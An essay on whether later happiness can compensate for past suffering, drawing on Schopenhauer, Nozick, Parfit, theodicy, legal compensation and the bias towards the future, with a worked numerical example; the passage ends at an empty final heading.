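# Can later wellbeing make up for suffering that has already happened?

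## What would it mean for a later good to make up for suffering?

Philosophers and theologians have long disagreed about whether happiness can make up for suffering that came before it. *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, by Simmons, examines a passage in which Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, argued that it cannot. Schopenhauer wrote that his present wellbeing does nothing to undo his earlier sufferings, and that the existence of any evil is enough to make the world's non-existence preferable. In everyday life, people often judge otherwise, as when they accept a painful operation for the sake of the healthy years after it.

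In theology the question bears on theodicy, the attempt to reconcile God's goodness with evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the task as explaining what reasons justify God in permitting the evils of the world. Many believers also expect a life after death to put right what went wrong in this one. Talbott points out in *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* that if lives end at death, no future compensation is possible for people who suffer the worst evils on earth, such as murdered children.

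Courts face a practical version of this question. Goodin (2010) writes in *Theories of compensation* that compensation serves to right what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries, both when a court awards damages and when a state pays for land it has taken. International law has a similar rule. In the Chorzów Factory case of 1928, a dispute over German-owned property in Upper Silesia, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of an illegal act and re-establish the situation that would probably have existed without it (extract reprinted by Trans-Lex).

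The question matters most for the far future, which could contain far more happiness and far more suffering than the past. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2023) sets out an argument from plausible principles that, when we compare populations, no amount of wellbeing can compensate for suffering of a certain depth. If that is right, the happiness of a vast civilisation might not make up for the worst lives in it, and anyone who influences which values shape the future would have to take this into account.

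### Six things the phrase can mean

Writers in these fields use the same words for different claims. Mogensen compares whole populations, whereas a court awards money to the injured person. *The Compensation Question*, an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that prioritizes preventing suffering, opens by asking whether anything can "morally outweigh or compensate for" extreme suffering, and does not distinguish between the two verbs. Another of the group's essays, *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, asks in what sense the pleasure of many people is supposed to outweigh the torment of one person who finds it unbearable. At least six claims need to be distinguished.

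Taken literally, making up for suffering would mean undoing it, so that it never happened. Nobody can undo a past event, but people can sometimes undo the damage it left, and the court in the Chorzów Factory case asked for no more than that. A surgeon who restores a torture victim's hand removes one effect of the torture, but the victim still went through the hours of pain.

A good outweighs suffering if it is large enough that the whole containing both is good on balance, no matter who receives the good. To compensate for suffering, the good must go to the individual who suffered and leave them no worse off overall than they would have been without the suffering.

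Suffering is defeated only if it belongs to a whole whose value is not the sum of the values of its parts (philosophers call this an organic unity), so that its badness no longer counts against the whole as it would alone. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams, in *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God*, takes the term "defeat" from Roderick Chisholm, who contrasted it with "balancing off", in which the good and bad parts of a whole cancel each other out. Adams's illustration is a small patch of ugly colour in a beautiful painting. To defeat the ugliness, the painter has to give the ugly patch a part in a composition that is beautiful with the patch in it, rather than add a pretty patch in the corner.

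Repair addresses wrongs, which are different from harms. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm gives the case of Olsson, who steals Anderson's bicycle. The theft deprives Anderson of a bicycle and also violates Anderson's right to it. A new bicycle makes up for the loss, as it would if the old one had rolled into a river, but it does not address the violation. Repair succeeds if the wrongdoer, or someone else answerable for the wrong, puts right the violation itself, through an apology, a sacrifice or some other means. Harms and wrongs can also occur separately. Earthquake victims need compensation even though nobody has wronged them, and a trespasser who breaks nothing commits a wrong without causing any loss.

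Finally, a good may justify suffering by supplying a reason that makes it permissible to cause or allow it. *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism* (Maitzen 2009) uses an example to argue that justification differs from compensation. If I harm you and then pay you, the payment may compensate you, but it does not justify the harm. The harm might be justified if I had to harm you to stop you from harming an innocent person. Maitzen (2010) adds that a court may well order the payment, but that no amount would justify the harm.

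### One bad year and forty good ones

An invented case shows how much outweighing can differ from compensation. A being suffers severely for one year, at a wellbeing of −10, and is then mildly happy for forty years, at +1 a year. On simple addition, the total returns to zero after ten good years and reaches +30 by the end of the life. The good years therefore far outweigh the suffering on this measure.

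Whether the being was compensated is still open. Robert Nozick (1974) held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a payment or other good fully compensates a victim exactly when it leaves the victim "no worse off than he otherwise would have been". Much of the later literature starts from this definition. It compares a life in which the victim undergoes the harmful act and receives the compensating good with a life in which the victim gets neither. The second life is the baseline, and finding it requires asking what would have happened without the suffering.

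Suppose the bad year would otherwise have been neutral, at 0. The answer then depends entirely on what the following forty years would have been like.

| The forty later years, had the suffering not happened | Baseline total | Actual total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 a year, just as they actually were | 40 | 30 | 10 below the baseline |
| +0.75 a year | 30 | 30 | exactly at the baseline |
| 0 a year | 0 | 30 | 30 above the baseline |

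The being's actual life is the same in every row. If the forty good years would have come anyway, the being is still 10 below its baseline when it dies, however pleasant they were. To reach the baseline, it would need 10 units of wellbeing that it would not otherwise have had, such as ten more years at +1 or a rise from +1 to +1.25 in each of the forty.

So the later good outweighs the suffering within this life once it exceeds 10. To compensate for the suffering, the *extra* later good, beyond what was coming anyway, has to reach 10. Later good can therefore outweigh suffering without compensating for it. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a being was heading for forty years at −1, but a rescuer lifts it to 0 after the bad year. Its life adds up to −10, which is bad on balance but far above its baseline of −40.

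The two tests also require different kinds of scale for measuring wellbeing. To say that a life is good on balance, we need a scale with a meaningful zero, a point at which a year is neither good nor bad. To compare two lives of the same length, we need only a scale that measures differences in wellbeing. Nozick noted that his own account assumes this weaker kind of scale.

Baselines are harder to fix than the table suggests, and Nozick admitted to passing over most of the difficulties. One is whether to compare the victim's life with how it was before the harm or with how it would have gone without the harm. Suppose the being had been living at +1, but an illness was about to bring it down to 0 for good. Its actual life falls 11 short of forty-one more years at +1, but comes out 30 ahead of the life it was about to have. The wording in the Chorzów Factory case favours the second method,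 since the court spoke of the situation that would have existed without the act. Discussions of compensation do not always distinguish the two. Hayenhjelm at one point describes Nozick's standard as a return to how well off the victim was *before* the harm, although the definition itself concerns how things would have gone *without* it.

Nozick asked whether the victim must be indifferent between the two lives at the time of the harm or at the time of the compensation. He observed that using the later date would encourage people to do harm, because victims recover over time and would accept less. The being in the example might settle for very little in its fortieth good year, and might have refused any offer during the bad one. Nozick also considered whether the wrongdoer owes less if the victim recovers by its own efforts, as the being might have done in climbing back to +1. His tentative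 answer was that the wrongdoer owes the loss that a reasonably prudent victim would have suffered, so sensible efforts to limit the damage do reduce the compensation.

Even a perfectly measured baseline is only a measure of wellbeing. The person in the last row of the table could be someone who lives at 0 because they lack food and shelter. An exploiter could put them through the bad year and then feed and house them for the next forty, and they would end 30 above the baseline. Hayenhjelm uses this kind of case to object to the idea that restoring someone's wellbeing is enough to right a wrong, because that idea would allow people to do almost anything to a victim who was poor enough to begin with.

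### Goods to the sufferer and goods to others

Suppose instead that the being dies at the end of the bad year, and a stranger has the forty years at +1. The total is still +30, so by simple addition the good still outweighs the suffering, even though the being who suffered received none of that good.

Schopenhauer denied that the good that exists "alongside or after" an evil can compensate for it. Simmons takes the good "alongside" to be other people's happiness at the same time, and the good "after" to be the same individual's later happiness. Rejecting each requires a separate argument, because someone could think that a stranger's happiness does nothing to make up for a person's suffering but that the person's own later happiness does a great deal.

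Adams makes a similar distinction in theology, between God's goodness as a producer of good worlds and God's goodness to each person in them. One of her cases is a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child. Adams doubts that the driver could find any consolation in the idea that God accepted the death as a side effect of creating the world with the best available balance of moral good over moral evil. She concludes that an account of how good the world is overall leaves open whether God has been good to him.

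Economists also face a version of this problem. Goodin mentions the New Welfare Economists, who judged policies by whether those who gain from a change *could* compensate those who lose. The stranger's forty units could cover the sufferer's loss of ten four times over. But unless someone actually transfers something to the sufferer, the sufferer stays at −10, and the possibility of compensation shows only that the gains are larger than the losses.

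The distinction between benefiting the sufferer and benefiting others is less clear when people choose to suffer for someone else. A person who donates bone marrow to an anonymous patient may get nothing back and still think the pain worthwhile. Maitzen applies the requirement that suffering benefit the sufferer only to undeserved, involuntary suffering, which excludes such cases.

### Before the event and after it

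When the judgement is made matters as much as who receives the later good. Before the bad year begins, someone may still be able to prevent it, and the question is whether to allow it. Once it is over, the question becomes what anyone can now do for the being that went through it. Nozick starts his discussion of compensation from the earlier standpoint, asking whether people may cross the boundaries that protect others as long as they compensate them, or whether some crossings are forbidden even with full compensation.

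The same benefit can look quite different before and after the suffering. Take the being whose forty good years would have come anyway, and suppose that a benefactor can add 10 units to its life. After the bad year, the gift raises the total from 30 to the baseline of 40. Before the bad year, the benefactor has a better option, which is to prevent the suffering and still give the 10 units, for a total of 50. Maitzen, replying to a critic named Gellman, makes much the same point about God: if a good would come to a person whether or not God permitted the suffering, it is hard to see how that good could help to justify permitting it. But if the good can come only through the suffering, preventing the suffering would mean giving up the good.

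Adams deliberately keeps the two standpoints apart. She thinks that human beings cannot even conceive of a plausible reason why God would permit the worst evils, and she does not try to supply one. She tries instead to show how God could still give the people caught up in those evils lives that are great goods to them. Someone could accept her account and still believe that God should have prevented the evils, or reject it and still believe that God had a good reason to permit them.

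## Can happiness at another time, or in another life, make up for suffering?

Most people think it is sensible to accept some pain now for a greater good later in their own life, but they are much less comfortable with making one person suffer so that someone else can be happier. Chappell and Meissner (2023) explain in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that the usual view of prudence allows us to add up harms and benefits across moments in a life, which is why going to the dentist can be worthwhile even though it is unpleasant. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much total wellbeing they produce, add up harms and benefits across different people in the same way.

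In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians take a principle of choice that suits one person, extend it to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. Nozick put the point in terms of compensation, arguing that a person whom we use for someone else's benefit has only one life and "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Both objections rest on the fact that a benefit to one person is not a benefit to another, which philosophers call the separateness of persons.

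Schopenhauer denied that happiness can make up for suffering, whether the happiness comes at another time in the same life or in someone else's life. If he was right, forty good years after a bad year do no more to make up for it than a stranger's forty good years would.

### Trades between people

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes two claims that critics of utilitarianism often conflate. The Claim about Compensation is that benefits to someone else cannot compensate a person for a burden. The Objection to Balancing is that such benefits cannot morally outweigh the burden either, so a larger gain to others is never enough on its own to justify imposing it. Someone who accepts this objection can still support taxing the rich to help the poor, if the reason is fairness rather than the size of the gain. Parfit accepts the Claim about Compensation, except where the benefits go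 to people we love. But he thinks a utilitarian can reject the Objection to Balancing, because one thing can matter more than another even when they occur in different people's lives.

If a stranger has the forty good years, a utilitarian can agree that nothing has compensated the being who suffered and still hold that the stranger's gain matters more than the being's loss. Parfit quotes the philosopher R. B. Perry's claim that the happiness of a million people utterly fails to compensate for the torture of one. Parfit calls this undeniable, but thinks Perry was wrong to treat it as an objection to weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

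Chappell and Meissner defend impartial weighing by pointing out that the people who would benefit also have only one life each, so having only one life does not give the person who loses out a veto. A harder worry is that if only the total counts, people might be interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that her indifference is a serious moral mistake, but deny that utilitarians have to make it. Utilitarians can treat each person's happiness as a distinct good that matters for that person's sake, in which case Connie should feel torn. Chappell writes that a benefit to one person may outweigh a smaller harm to another, but "this does not cancel it".

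Utilitarians who answer in this way no longer claim that the loser is compensated. Rawls and Nozick rely on a contrast with trades within a single life, where the person who bears the loss also gets the later good. Schopenhauer rejected that contrast.

### Schopenhauer's argument, step by step

The argument comes from chapter 46 of the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation*. Schopenhauer writes there that future pleasures never abolish present pain, because they "fill their time" just as the pain fills its own. Simmons reconstructs the reasoning as follows. A life is worth living only if it contains no uncompensated evils. Every life contains some, so no life is worth living. To show that every life contains uncompensated evils, Simmons uses three premises:

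- Every life has moments that contain evils and no goods that compensate for them at the time.
- Only goods in the same life can compensate for an evil, and they must come either at the same time or at another time.
- A good at one time in a life cannot compensate for an evil at another time in that life.

Simmons finds moments of unrelieved evil at the end and the beginning of life. Dying can be nothing but agony, and babies cry because they are teething or hungry. Since everyone has been a baby, even the most fortunate lives contain such moments. Counting only goods in the same life is another application of the separateness of persons.

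Most readers will doubt that pleasure and pain at different times cannot compensate one another, and Schopenhauer's published works offer little support for this claim beyond the remark about pleasures filling their time. In the margin of a notebook, he added that they can no more do so than one individual's happiness can compensate for another's suffering. In the end, he wrote, it is "all the same" whether the pleasure and pain occur in one consciousness or in two.

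Simmons draws from this note an *experiential requirement*, that a good can compensate for an evil only if the sufferer experiences the two together. A neighbour's pleasure cannot compensate for my toothache because I cannot feel it alongside the pain. But I cannot feel my own pleasure next year alongside today's pain either. Simmons concludes that the separateness of *experiences* determines whether compensation is possible, and that the separateness of persons is only one example of it.

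The requirement limits what can compensate for suffering without settling what is good. Health and freedom may be good for someone who never notices them, but on this view they help make up for that person's suffering only if they bring some comfort during it. Simmons imagines a cult whose members torture their children in the belief that friendly aliens will then carry the children off to paradise. The parents may love their children deeply, and that love may be good for the children, but it does not seem to compensate them for the torture.

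Wilhelm Windelband, a German philosopher who rejected Schopenhauer's account of pleasure, agreed with him here. In 1876, he wrote that pleasure can compensate for displeasure only when one individual feels both at once. He endorsed a saying that today's glass of beer does not compensate for the thirst of ten years ago. He also concluded that it is meaningless to ask whether the world's pleasures or pains are greater in total unless some universal consciousness feels them all together. This threatens the idea that pleasure can outweigh pain, as well as the idea that it can compensate for it.

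In the running example, the experiential requirement means that neither forty years at +1 nor four hundred would compensate for any of the bad year. The same applies within the bad year. Its total of −10 covers twelve months that presumably included some better hours, and those hours could not compensate for the worst ones either.

Simmons admits that this reading does not fit everything Schopenhauer wrote. Schopenhauer claimed that the mere existence of evil settles the matter, whereas on Simmons's reading a good can compensate for an evil it accompanies. These claims would be consistent if pain always crowded out pleasure, so that no good ever accompanied an evil. But Simmons finds the evidence that Schopenhauer believed this far from compelling, and prefers to conclude that Schopenhauer overstated his case.

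### Pleasure as the absence of pain

Other commentators look for the missing reason in Schopenhauer's theory of happiness. He held that all happiness is negative, meaning it is only the satisfaction of a want or the end of a pain. In his view, we feel pain but not its absence, and we tend to notice our health only after we lose it. On what Simmons calls the standard interpretation, life's goods are therefore empty, so they cannot compensate for anything. Simmons objects that we feel some pleasures directly, as when we savour a meal, and that some pleasures follow no pain or desire, as when a sleeper wakes to beautiful music.

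Bather Woods, in *The Standard Interpretation of Schopenhauer's Compensation Argument for Pessimism*, defends a version of the argument in which life's goods still have value. Relief is valuable because it is better to be free of pain than in it, but it does not compensate anyone for having suffered. Someone who was being bullied is much better off once the bullying stops, but has not been compensated for it. If every good in life is only the absence or end of some evil, then nothing in life can compensate us for its evils. This fits Schopenhauer's habit of describing life in financial terms, as a debt or as a business that does not cover its costs.

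Bullying is a wrong as well as a harm, so part of what the victim is still owed may be an apology or some other repair. But a toothache wrongs nobody, and the relief when it stops does not make up for the hours of pain either.

This reading changes the running example more than the experiential requirement does. If happiness is only the absence of suffering, no year can rise above 0, so the forty later years could not be at +1. At best they would be free of pain and boredom, which for Schopenhauer was all that earthly happiness was. The being's life would total −10 at best, however long it lasted, so its later years could not even outweigh the bad one.

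The argument then depends entirely on whether positive pleasures exist. Bather Woods suggests that a person who savours food is continually comparing it with an earlier state of want. When a pleasure follows no want, the person may be comparing their situation with a merely possible misfortune, as when someone safe on land watches a ship in a storm and is glad not to be aboard. Bather Woods concedes that harder cases remain, such as a child who is constantly excited in the days before Christmas. These explanations seem strained to me for music, since a listener absorbed in a piece does not appear to be comparing it with anything.

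Bather Woods also doubts the experiential requirement itself. Many people will not find it plausible, and it is unclear why experiences at different times cannot be related in the way it requires. There is little independent evidence that Schopenhauer held it. On Bather Woods's reading, Schopenhauer assumes in the notebook remark that pleasure never makes up for pain, and adds only that this is as true within a life as between lives.

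### Dentists, infants and the value of being alive

Going to the dentist is an obvious counterexample to the ban on compensation across time, but it tests the ban only if the patient accepts pain for the sake of later *pleasure*. In Chappell and Meissner's version, the patient accepts some pain to avoid greater harm later. Schopenhauer could approve of that, since less uncompensated pain is better than more. Frederick Beiser, a historian of philosophy, gives an example that does involve pleasure. He objects that most people would put up with root canal treatment for the pleasure of eating with their own teeth.

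Simmons replies that the patient can look forward to those meals while sitting in the chair. The anticipation occurs during the pain, so it can compensate for that pain, although the meals cannot. But suppose two patients feel the same pain and hope, and the treatment works for only one of them. On Simmons's account, both receive the same compensation, even though one goes on to enjoy decades of good meals and the other loses the tooth. A third patient, too frightened to look forward to anything, receives none, however well the treatment goes. Most people would say that compensation for the pain depends partly on whether the treatment works.

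Thomas Nagel's view of experience threatens a different premise, that some moments contain only evil. Nagel holds that experience is good in itself, whatever its content, so life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones. If so, every conscious moment contains at least one good. Schopenhauer thought boredom proved the opposite, because if existence had value in itself, merely existing would satisfy us. Simmons thinks Schopenhauer goes too far, and says only that someone could reasonably be indifferent between not existing and having experiences with nothing good or bad in them. Even if Nagel is right, the good of being conscious may be too small to make up for much suffering, since a year at −10 is bad even after we count any value in simply being alive.

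Parfit's exception for people we love causes more trouble. Parents who give up sleep and take on extra work for their children often feel that the children's gains make up for it. Most of us also care about our future selves. If caring about someone allows their good to compensate for our burdens, our own future good should be able to compensate for them too. Compensation would then be possible both between lives and across time.

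Simmons concedes that this objection may succeed for adults but argues that it fails for babies. A baby in pain does not care about the adult it will become and does not endure the pain for that adult's sake. A parent may accept the pain on the baby's behalf, but Simmons replies that the intention must be the sufferer's own. Since everyone was once a baby, every life would still contain some uncompensated evil.

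This reply keeps the conclusion but changes the reason for it. If a benefit that arrives after a parent's death can compensate for the parent's sacrifice, a good can compensate for an evil without anyone feeling the two together. Compensation now depends on whether the sufferer cared about the good or intended it, and Simmons needs a separate argument that no other connection is enough. Parfit's case of the Child's Burden suggests that another connection can be. In it, we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child who is too young to take comfort in any later benefit. The hardship will lead either to a greater benefit for the same child in adulthood or to a similar benefit for someone else, such as a younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits. That would be hard to explain if the adult's benefit could do no more for the child than the brother's could.

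Simmons also considers whether the goodness of a life as a whole could compensate for the evils in its parts. A life might be good as a whole because it contains more good than evil. Simmons answers that this cannot be enough, since the order of good and bad things also seems to matter. But order and amount could both matter, so this reply does not show that the amount is irrelevant.

### What holds a life together

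Parfit describes another argument for Schopenhauer's conclusion, based on personal identity. A later good can compensate someone for suffering only if the person who receives it is the person who suffered. On what Parfit calls the Non-Reductionist View, being the same person over time is a deep further fact, beyond any physical or psychological links. Parfit is a Reductionist, and thinks that identity over time consists only in such links, much as a nation's existence consists only in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

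Some of these links weaken with time. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) distinguishes continuity from connectedness. Two stages of a life are connected when direct links join them, such as a memory of an earlier experience or an intention that the person later carries out. They are continuous when a chain of such links joins them, even if the older person remembers nothing of the younger. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit suggests that we might speak of an earlier and a later self where it is weak. He imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document giving the land to the peasants and asks his wife to promise never to let him revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of her husband as only his later self.

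In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit applies this idea to compensation. A Reductionist might say that benefits to an adult cannot fully compensate for burdens on the child, because the two are only weakly connected. The benefit would then have to be much larger than the burden to outweigh it. Parfit gives no formula, but suppose, for illustration, that a later good's power to compensate falls steadily from full strength to nothing over the being's forty later years. In one version of the example, the being lived those years at +1 instead of +0.75, and the extra 10 units exactly covered its loss. Under this discount, they would cover only half of it.

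A more radical argument rules out compensation across time. Parfit imagines that he divides into two people, Lefty and Righty, each of whom is psychologically continuous with him. Suppose that the Non-Reductionist View is true and that Parfit is Righty. Before the division he enjoyed years of luxury, so it may be fair to give Righty less now. Lefty seems to remember the same luxury but never enjoyed it, so it would arguably be unfair to give Lefty less. If so, psychological continuity is not enough for compensation. But if Reductionists are right, physical and psychological continuity is all that anyone has. No benefit could then compensate for a burden at another time, even in the same life. Only a simultaneous benefit could compensate, as when a mountaineer's face hurts in a freezing wind but the view is sublime.

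Parfit thinks people can defensibly accept or deny this conclusion. Someone convinced that ordinary people can be compensated over time could instead infer that continuity was enough for Lefty to be compensated too.

Larry Temkin argued, in correspondence with Parfit, that the unity of consciousness at a single moment does not seem any deeper than the continuity between one moment and the next. A Reductionist who rejects compensation over time should therefore reject simultaneous compensation too. Temkin's point is also a problem for the experiential requirement. Suppose the mountaineer sees the view one second after the gust of wind. If the view can still compensate for the pain, we need some reason why a good can compensate for pain a second earlier but not a day earlier. If it cannot, hardly any good ever compensates for suffering.

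Rejecting compensation across time also creates a problem for people who worry most about suffering, because many of them believe that long suffering in one life is worse than the same amount spread over many lives. Parfit points out that this belief depends on treating a life as a unit that extends through time, which is incompatible with the radical argument. If only states at particular times matter, concern for the worst off becomes concern for the worst experiences, whoever has them. This comes close to negative utilitarianism, which puts relieving suffering ahead of promoting happiness. Parfit finds it plausible that relieving suffering should count for more than utilitarians usually allow, but he does not give it absolute priority.

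Reductionism also affects whether a benefit to one person can make up for another's suffering. If the unity of a life is less deep than we thought, so is the boundary between one life and another, and it may matter less that a benefit goes to someone other than the sufferer. For this reason, Parfit thinks his view gives utilitarianism some support, even though it leaves less room for compensation. Nagel disagreed. He thought a change in our view of identity could alter only the size of the units among which we distribute benefits fairly. In a review of the book, Robert Adams (1989) also strongly disagreed with Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality.

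### Impossible, or only not erased?

Simmons discusses another reading of Schopenhauer, similar to those of the commentators Johannes Volkelt and Georg Simmel. On this reading, evil absolutely ought not to exist, so only removing it would be enough, and nobody can remove what has already happened. Simmons doubts that Schopenhauer meant this. Schopenhauer's talk of "wiping off" evils belongs to a metaphor about repaying debts, and his concern was that pleasure and pain come at different times, regardless of which comes first. Even if this were his argument, it would show only that later happiness does not undo past suffering, which defenders of compensation already accept.

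Simmons's own version is meant to prove more, but it relies on two different standards of compensation. Plausibly, a life is worth living only if its goods make up for its evils overall, and every life contains some pain that no good accompanied at the time. But the pessimistic conclusion follows only if making up for an evil overall requires a good that the sufferer feels at the same time. This claim, the experiential requirement, has little support.

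Nozick's standard compares whole lives, so the being can reach its baseline even though it felt none of the later benefit during the bad year. Parfit's argument about identity is a more serious challenge to this standard, because it gives a reason to doubt that a whole life is the right thing to compare.

Schopenhauer was still right that the later years don't make the bad year any less bad. Parfit makes a similar point about someone who suffers intensely near the end of a life well worth living. He calls suffering "compensated" when it falls within a life worth living, a looser standard than Nozick's, but he insists that we cannot defensibly deny that such suffering is bad.

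Simmons ends with three claims that cannot all be true, given what happens to us in infancy: a life is worth living only if its goods at least partly compensate for its evils, goods can compensate for evils only if the two are related in experience, and some lives are worth living. We could resolve the conflict by rejecting the first claim and saying that life's goods can be worth its evils without compensating for them. Simmons thinks this would be a surprising result. It is less surprising if we distinguish compensating for an evil from outweighing it, since a good can be larger than an evil whether or not anyone experiences the two together.

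Parfit took this approach when he considered the world as a whole. He imagined a history in which, for every person whose life was wretched but not extremely bad, at least a hundred people had lives well worth living. He thought it would be "too extreme" to demand that such a world contain no uncompensated suffering. In *On what matters* (Parfit 2011), he was inclined to believe that human history so far has been worth it in utilitarian terms, because it has contained more happiness than suffering, but he conceded that this might be wishful thinking.

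Even if Simmons's version of the argument succeeds, it does not imply that anyone should want to stop living. Uncompensated past evils would show that a life was not worth *starting*, but it could still be worth continuing if no more such evils lay ahead. The being in the example could fully accept Schopenhauer's view of its bad year and, once that year was over, still have good reason to want the next forty.

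## Does suffering still count once it is over?

Someone might think that the being in the example needs no compensation. By its fortieth good year, it may hardly think about the bad one. Parfit had this attitude to his own past. The worst suffering he could remember lasted three days in 1979, and thinking about them did not distress him at all. If past suffering no longer matters even to the person who went through it, perhaps there is nothing left to make up for. Some people reach this conclusion from how we feel about past pain, and others from the idea that the past no longer exists.

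### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

In a case called My Past or Future Operations, Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. Patients get no anaesthetic because the surgeon needs their cooperation, but the staff then give them a drug that removes all memory of the last few hours. Parfit asks whether he has had his operation yet. The nurse knows that one patient had a ten-hour operation yesterday and another will have a one-hour operation later today, but cannot remember which of them he is. While the nurse goes to check, Parfit hopes he is the first patient, because he would rather have ten hours of agony in the past than one hour still to come.

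The drug makes the comparison fair, because without it the first patient might have painful memories that the second could not yet have. Parfit also gives a version with no memory loss, in which he either had five hours of pain yesterday, or had two hours yesterday and will have another hour today. He again prefers the first, although it means more pain in total.

Most people seem to agree with him. In a survey reported by the philosophy blog Dance of Reason (2016), 73% preferred the ten past hours to the one future hour, and 84% did when the case didn't involve forgetting. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Wheeler found that people prefer their pain to be in the past and will accept extra past pain to avoid future pain. Philosophers call this preference, along with the preference for pleasures to be in the future, the bias towards the future.

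The bias does not apply to everything bad. In *Time*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2013) imagines learning that his wife plans to be unfaithful to him that week. As the days pass, it makes no difference to him whether the affair has just happened or is about to. Parfit likewise exempts events that bring pride or shame. So a torture victim could be very glad that the pain is over and still mind as much as ever that someone tortured them.

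Being relieved that pain is over is also different from judging that it did no harm. Suppose the ten-hour operation should have taken one hour, and the surgeon's carelessness caused the other nine. The hospital could still owe the patient something, even though he is relieved this morning. All ten hours would still count under Nozick's standard. Parfit himself warns that our calm about past suffering does not show that it wasn't bad.

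### Is the preference a mistake?

Many philosophers think it is irrational to postpone a pain if doing so makes it worse. *Bias Towards the Future*, a survey of the debate, traces this view to Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, who held that we have no reason to care more about our wellbeing at a given time merely because that time is near. But if we care less about a pain because it is past, we are also responding only to when it happens. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) conclude that anyone who rejects the bias towards the near should also reject this bias towards the future and be completely neutral about time.

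Parfit argues that our inability to affect the past does not explain why we care less about it. He imagines prisoners who know that they will be tortured later today and can do nothing about it. They have no more control over the coming torture than over what happened yesterday, but they still dread it and would be greatly relieved to have it behind them. Hare considers an evolutionary defence of this bias towards the future, that our ancestors did better by attending to what was ahead, and replies that he can focus on what he can control without having the bias. Parfit thinks the bias makes us worse off, especially in old age, because people who enjoyed looking back as much as looking forward would find the end of life much less depressing.

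Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that the bias can also lead people to act against their own interests. A patient enters hospital on Monday with an equal chance of having either of two courses of surgery. The early course is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three painful hours on Thursday. The patient forgets each operation once it is over. The patient also dislikes risk enough to accept a little more expected pain to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes.

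On Monday all the pain is still to come, and the early course seems worse because it involves five hours of pain, while the late course involves three. So the patient accepts a pill that shortens the early course and lengthens the late one. By Wednesday, Tuesday's operation no longer matters to a patient with the bias. The late course now seems worse because it has three hours of pain left, while the early course has one. So the patient accepts a second pill, which lengthens the early course and shortens the late one.

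| | Monday's pill | Wednesday's pill | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | 29 minutes less pain | 30 minutes more | 1 minute more |
| Late course | 31 minutes more pain | 30 minutes less | 1 minute more |

The patient ends up with an extra minute of pain on either course and gains nothing. Knowing about both offers in advance does not help, because each day the patient prefers to take that day's pill whatever happens with the other one. Dougherty calls such a person a "pain pump". With some hesitation, he blames the bias, but we could instead blame the patient's dislike of risk or deny that being exploitable in this way is irrational.

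In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), Dougherty argues instead from the claim that reason requires us to adopt an exchange rate between pain and other kinds of good. Suppose a climber thinks that reaching a summit is worth exactly ten hours of pain. If the pain stops mattering once it is over but the achievement still matters, the climber's exchange rate has changed, even though the climb was exactly as painful as expected.

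Hare is not convinced by the pain pump argument. On Monday the patient cannot control what they will do on Wednesday, so they could never ensure, just by deciding to, that they refuse both pills. Hare thinks we cannot fairly criticise people for failing to do something that no decision of theirs would have achieved. Dougherty concedes that the argument is also weaker if we think of Monday's patient and Wednesday's patient as different agents, which is close to Parfit's idea of earlier and later selves.

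Hare knows of no good, persuasive argument for or against the bias. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, also finds it surprisingly hard to justify the ways we care about time. So it may be rational for the being to look back on its bad year with indifference, but it does not follow that anyone else should be indifferent to that year.

### Someone else's past pain

Parfit imagines that he is living in exile and rarely gets news of his mother, who is fatally ill. He hears that she faces months of terrible pain before she dies, and is deeply distressed. The next day he learns that she has already suffered those months of pain and died. Parfit thinks he would be only a little less distressed, although learning that he himself had gone through similar pain in the past would leave him unmoved. His distress would be much the same if she had been free of pain for a month before she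 died, so it is not only about how her life ended.

Hare finds that his attitude to his daughter's past pain depends on how far away she is. In one case, he drives to her college and finds her asleep. She has either had a more painful dental operation yesterday or will have a less painful one today, and he hopes it was yesterday. In another, she is at a remote monastery and he will not be in touch with her for two months. Here he hopes for the less painful operation, even though it is still to come. Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter* (2021) quotes Hare's report that a large majority of the people he asked had different preferences in two such cases, and thought a parent who felt otherwise would be making a kind of mistake.

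Hare shows that these preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose he does not know which of two monasteries his daughter is in. He flies to one and his wife flies to the other. He is better at calming her before an operation, and his wife is better at comforting her afterwards. He therefore has four preferences:

- If she is far away, he would rather she had the milder operation today than the worse one yesterday.
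- If she has already had the worse operation, he would rather she were far away, with his wife.
- If she is near, he would rather she had the worse operation yesterday than the milder one today.
- If the milder operation is still to come, he would rather she were near, with him.

These preferences are circular. If rational people do not have circular preferences, Hare cannot rationally have the bias on his daughter's behalf only when she is nearby. He could avoid this by always having the bias on her behalf or never having it.

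What prompts each attitude matters in deciding which to give up. At the bedside, Hare is vividly aware of how his daughter is now. From far away, he thinks about how much pain her life will have contained. Courts, historians and anyone asking whether a victim's life has reached its baseline are in the second position. *What's Going On with Parfit's Surgery Cases?* (Weijers, 2019) suggests that when we evaluate lives, we generally care about what happens in them and not about when. The evidence is mixed, however, since Wheeler found that people prefer other people's pain, like their own, to be in the past.

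### Whether the past exists

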